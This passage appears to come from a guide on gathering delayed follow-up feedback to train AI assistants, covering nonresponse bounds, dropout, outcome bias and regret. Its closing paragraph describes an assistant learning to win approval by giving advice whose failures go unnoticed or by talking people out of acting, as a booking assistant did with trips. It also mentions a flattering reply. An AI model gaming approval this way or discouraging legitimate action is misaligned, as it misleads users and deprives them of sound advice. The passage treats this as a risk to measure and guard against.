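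Next, the requester describes what happened, starting with facts that others can confirm, such as the date of a repair. If the answer affected another person, the form can include a question about how that person reacted, but the requester may not know. For example, a man who stopped calling his sister because of a flattering reply may still be satisfied with it weeks later if he never learned why she left him out of her plans.

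Finally, the form shows the original answer again and asks whether requesters would want the same answer, first given what they knew at the time and then given what they know now. If many say yes to the first and no to the second, they may have had bad luck, or the answer may have failed to ask about something important.

To get a preference label, the developer can show the requester both original answers, hide the earlier choice and ask which one they would pick now. The requester knows how only one of them turned out, so the new choice is still partly a guess. The developer can also train on a simpler judgment of whether a single answer was good or bad. Williams and colleagues used a training method designed for such labels, which doesn't need pairs.

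Requesters can change their labels for reasons unrelated to what happened when they acted on the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, requesters changed about a third of their choices after three days. A developer should therefore ask a random group of requesters again before they have had time to act. If 32% of this group change their labels, compared with 35% of those who have acted, the consequences of acting probably had little effect on the labels.

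### When most people don't reply

Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer and 80% approve of it immediately. Two weeks later, the developer asks them all again. Only 30% reply, and half of these approve. (The numbers are invented.)

It is tempting to report that approval fell from 80% to 50%. But the developer has heard from 300 people, of whom 150 approve, and knows nothing about the later views of the other 700. If none of those 700 approve, the true figure is 15%. If all of them do, it is 85%. In general, when a share r of people reply and a share p of these approve,

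$$rp \;\le\; \text{true approval} \;\le\; rp + (1-r)$$

The original 80% is inside this range, so the developer can't conclude that approval fell. The developer can check whether the people who replied had given unusual immediate labels, but this doesn't show what happened afterwards to the people who didn't reply.

As with users who ignore an invitation to compare answers, paying a random sample of the silent people helps a lot. Suppose the developer makes this offer to 100 of the 700, and 80 reply, of whom 52 approve. Counting the remaining 20 first as disapproving and then as approving, between 52% and 72% of this sample approve. The range for all 1,000 people becomes

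$$0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.52 \approx 51\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.72 \approx 65\%$$

Because the 100 are a sample, the developer should allow about 7 more points on each side, for a range of roughly 45% to 72%. This range is still wide, but it no longer includes 80%, so approval did fall.

It is better to prevent people from dropping out. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the follow-up, and about 95% of participants returned. With so few missing, the share of all participants who would have said they followed the advice must be between about 72% and 77%. Akbulut and colleagues sent three reminders for each session and paid a $4 bonus for completing all five. They excluded anyone who missed a day, which is simple but may leave out the people who liked the assistant least. A developer should keep the earlier labels of people who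 drop out and report how many people dropped out.

### Luck and regret

Good advice can turn out badly, and people tend to judge a decision by its result rather than by what they knew when they made it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) lists this tendency, called outcome bias, among well-evidenced cognitive biases.

Suppose 100 people ask whether to pay $40 for an inspection before buying a used car. Ten of the cars have a hidden fault that would cost the buyer $1,000. Without inspections, the average loss is $100, so inspecting every car saves $60 per person on average. But the inspection finds nothing for 90 of the buyers. If everyone judges by their own result, 90% of the follow-up labels will favor skipping the inspection.

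The arithmetic resembles the ibuprofen example, but adding facts about the requester to the reward model's input wouldn't help here, because nobody knew which cars were faulty when the requesters asked. The developer needs to compare average results instead of counting satisfied people. If it randomly advises one group to inspect and another to skip the inspection, and people follow the advice, about 200 people in each group would give it a roughly 80% chance of detecting the $60 difference.

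Regret also distorts requesters' later ratings, because people compare what happened with what they imagine would have happened otherwise. Someone who turned down a job may regret it because they picture only the higher salary and not the layoffs six months later. Someone who took the job and moved their family across the country may insist it was the right choice because admitting a mistake would be painful. Asking for facts, such as whether they still have the job, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

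Training on follow-up labels could also teach an assistant new ways to win approval. It might give advice whose failures people rarely notice, or recommend doing nothing, much as the booking assistant learned to talk people out of their trips. A developer should keep some follow-up labels out of training and use them to decide whether to release a new version. The developer should also count how often the assistant advises people against acting, and have outside raters check whether those warnings were justified.
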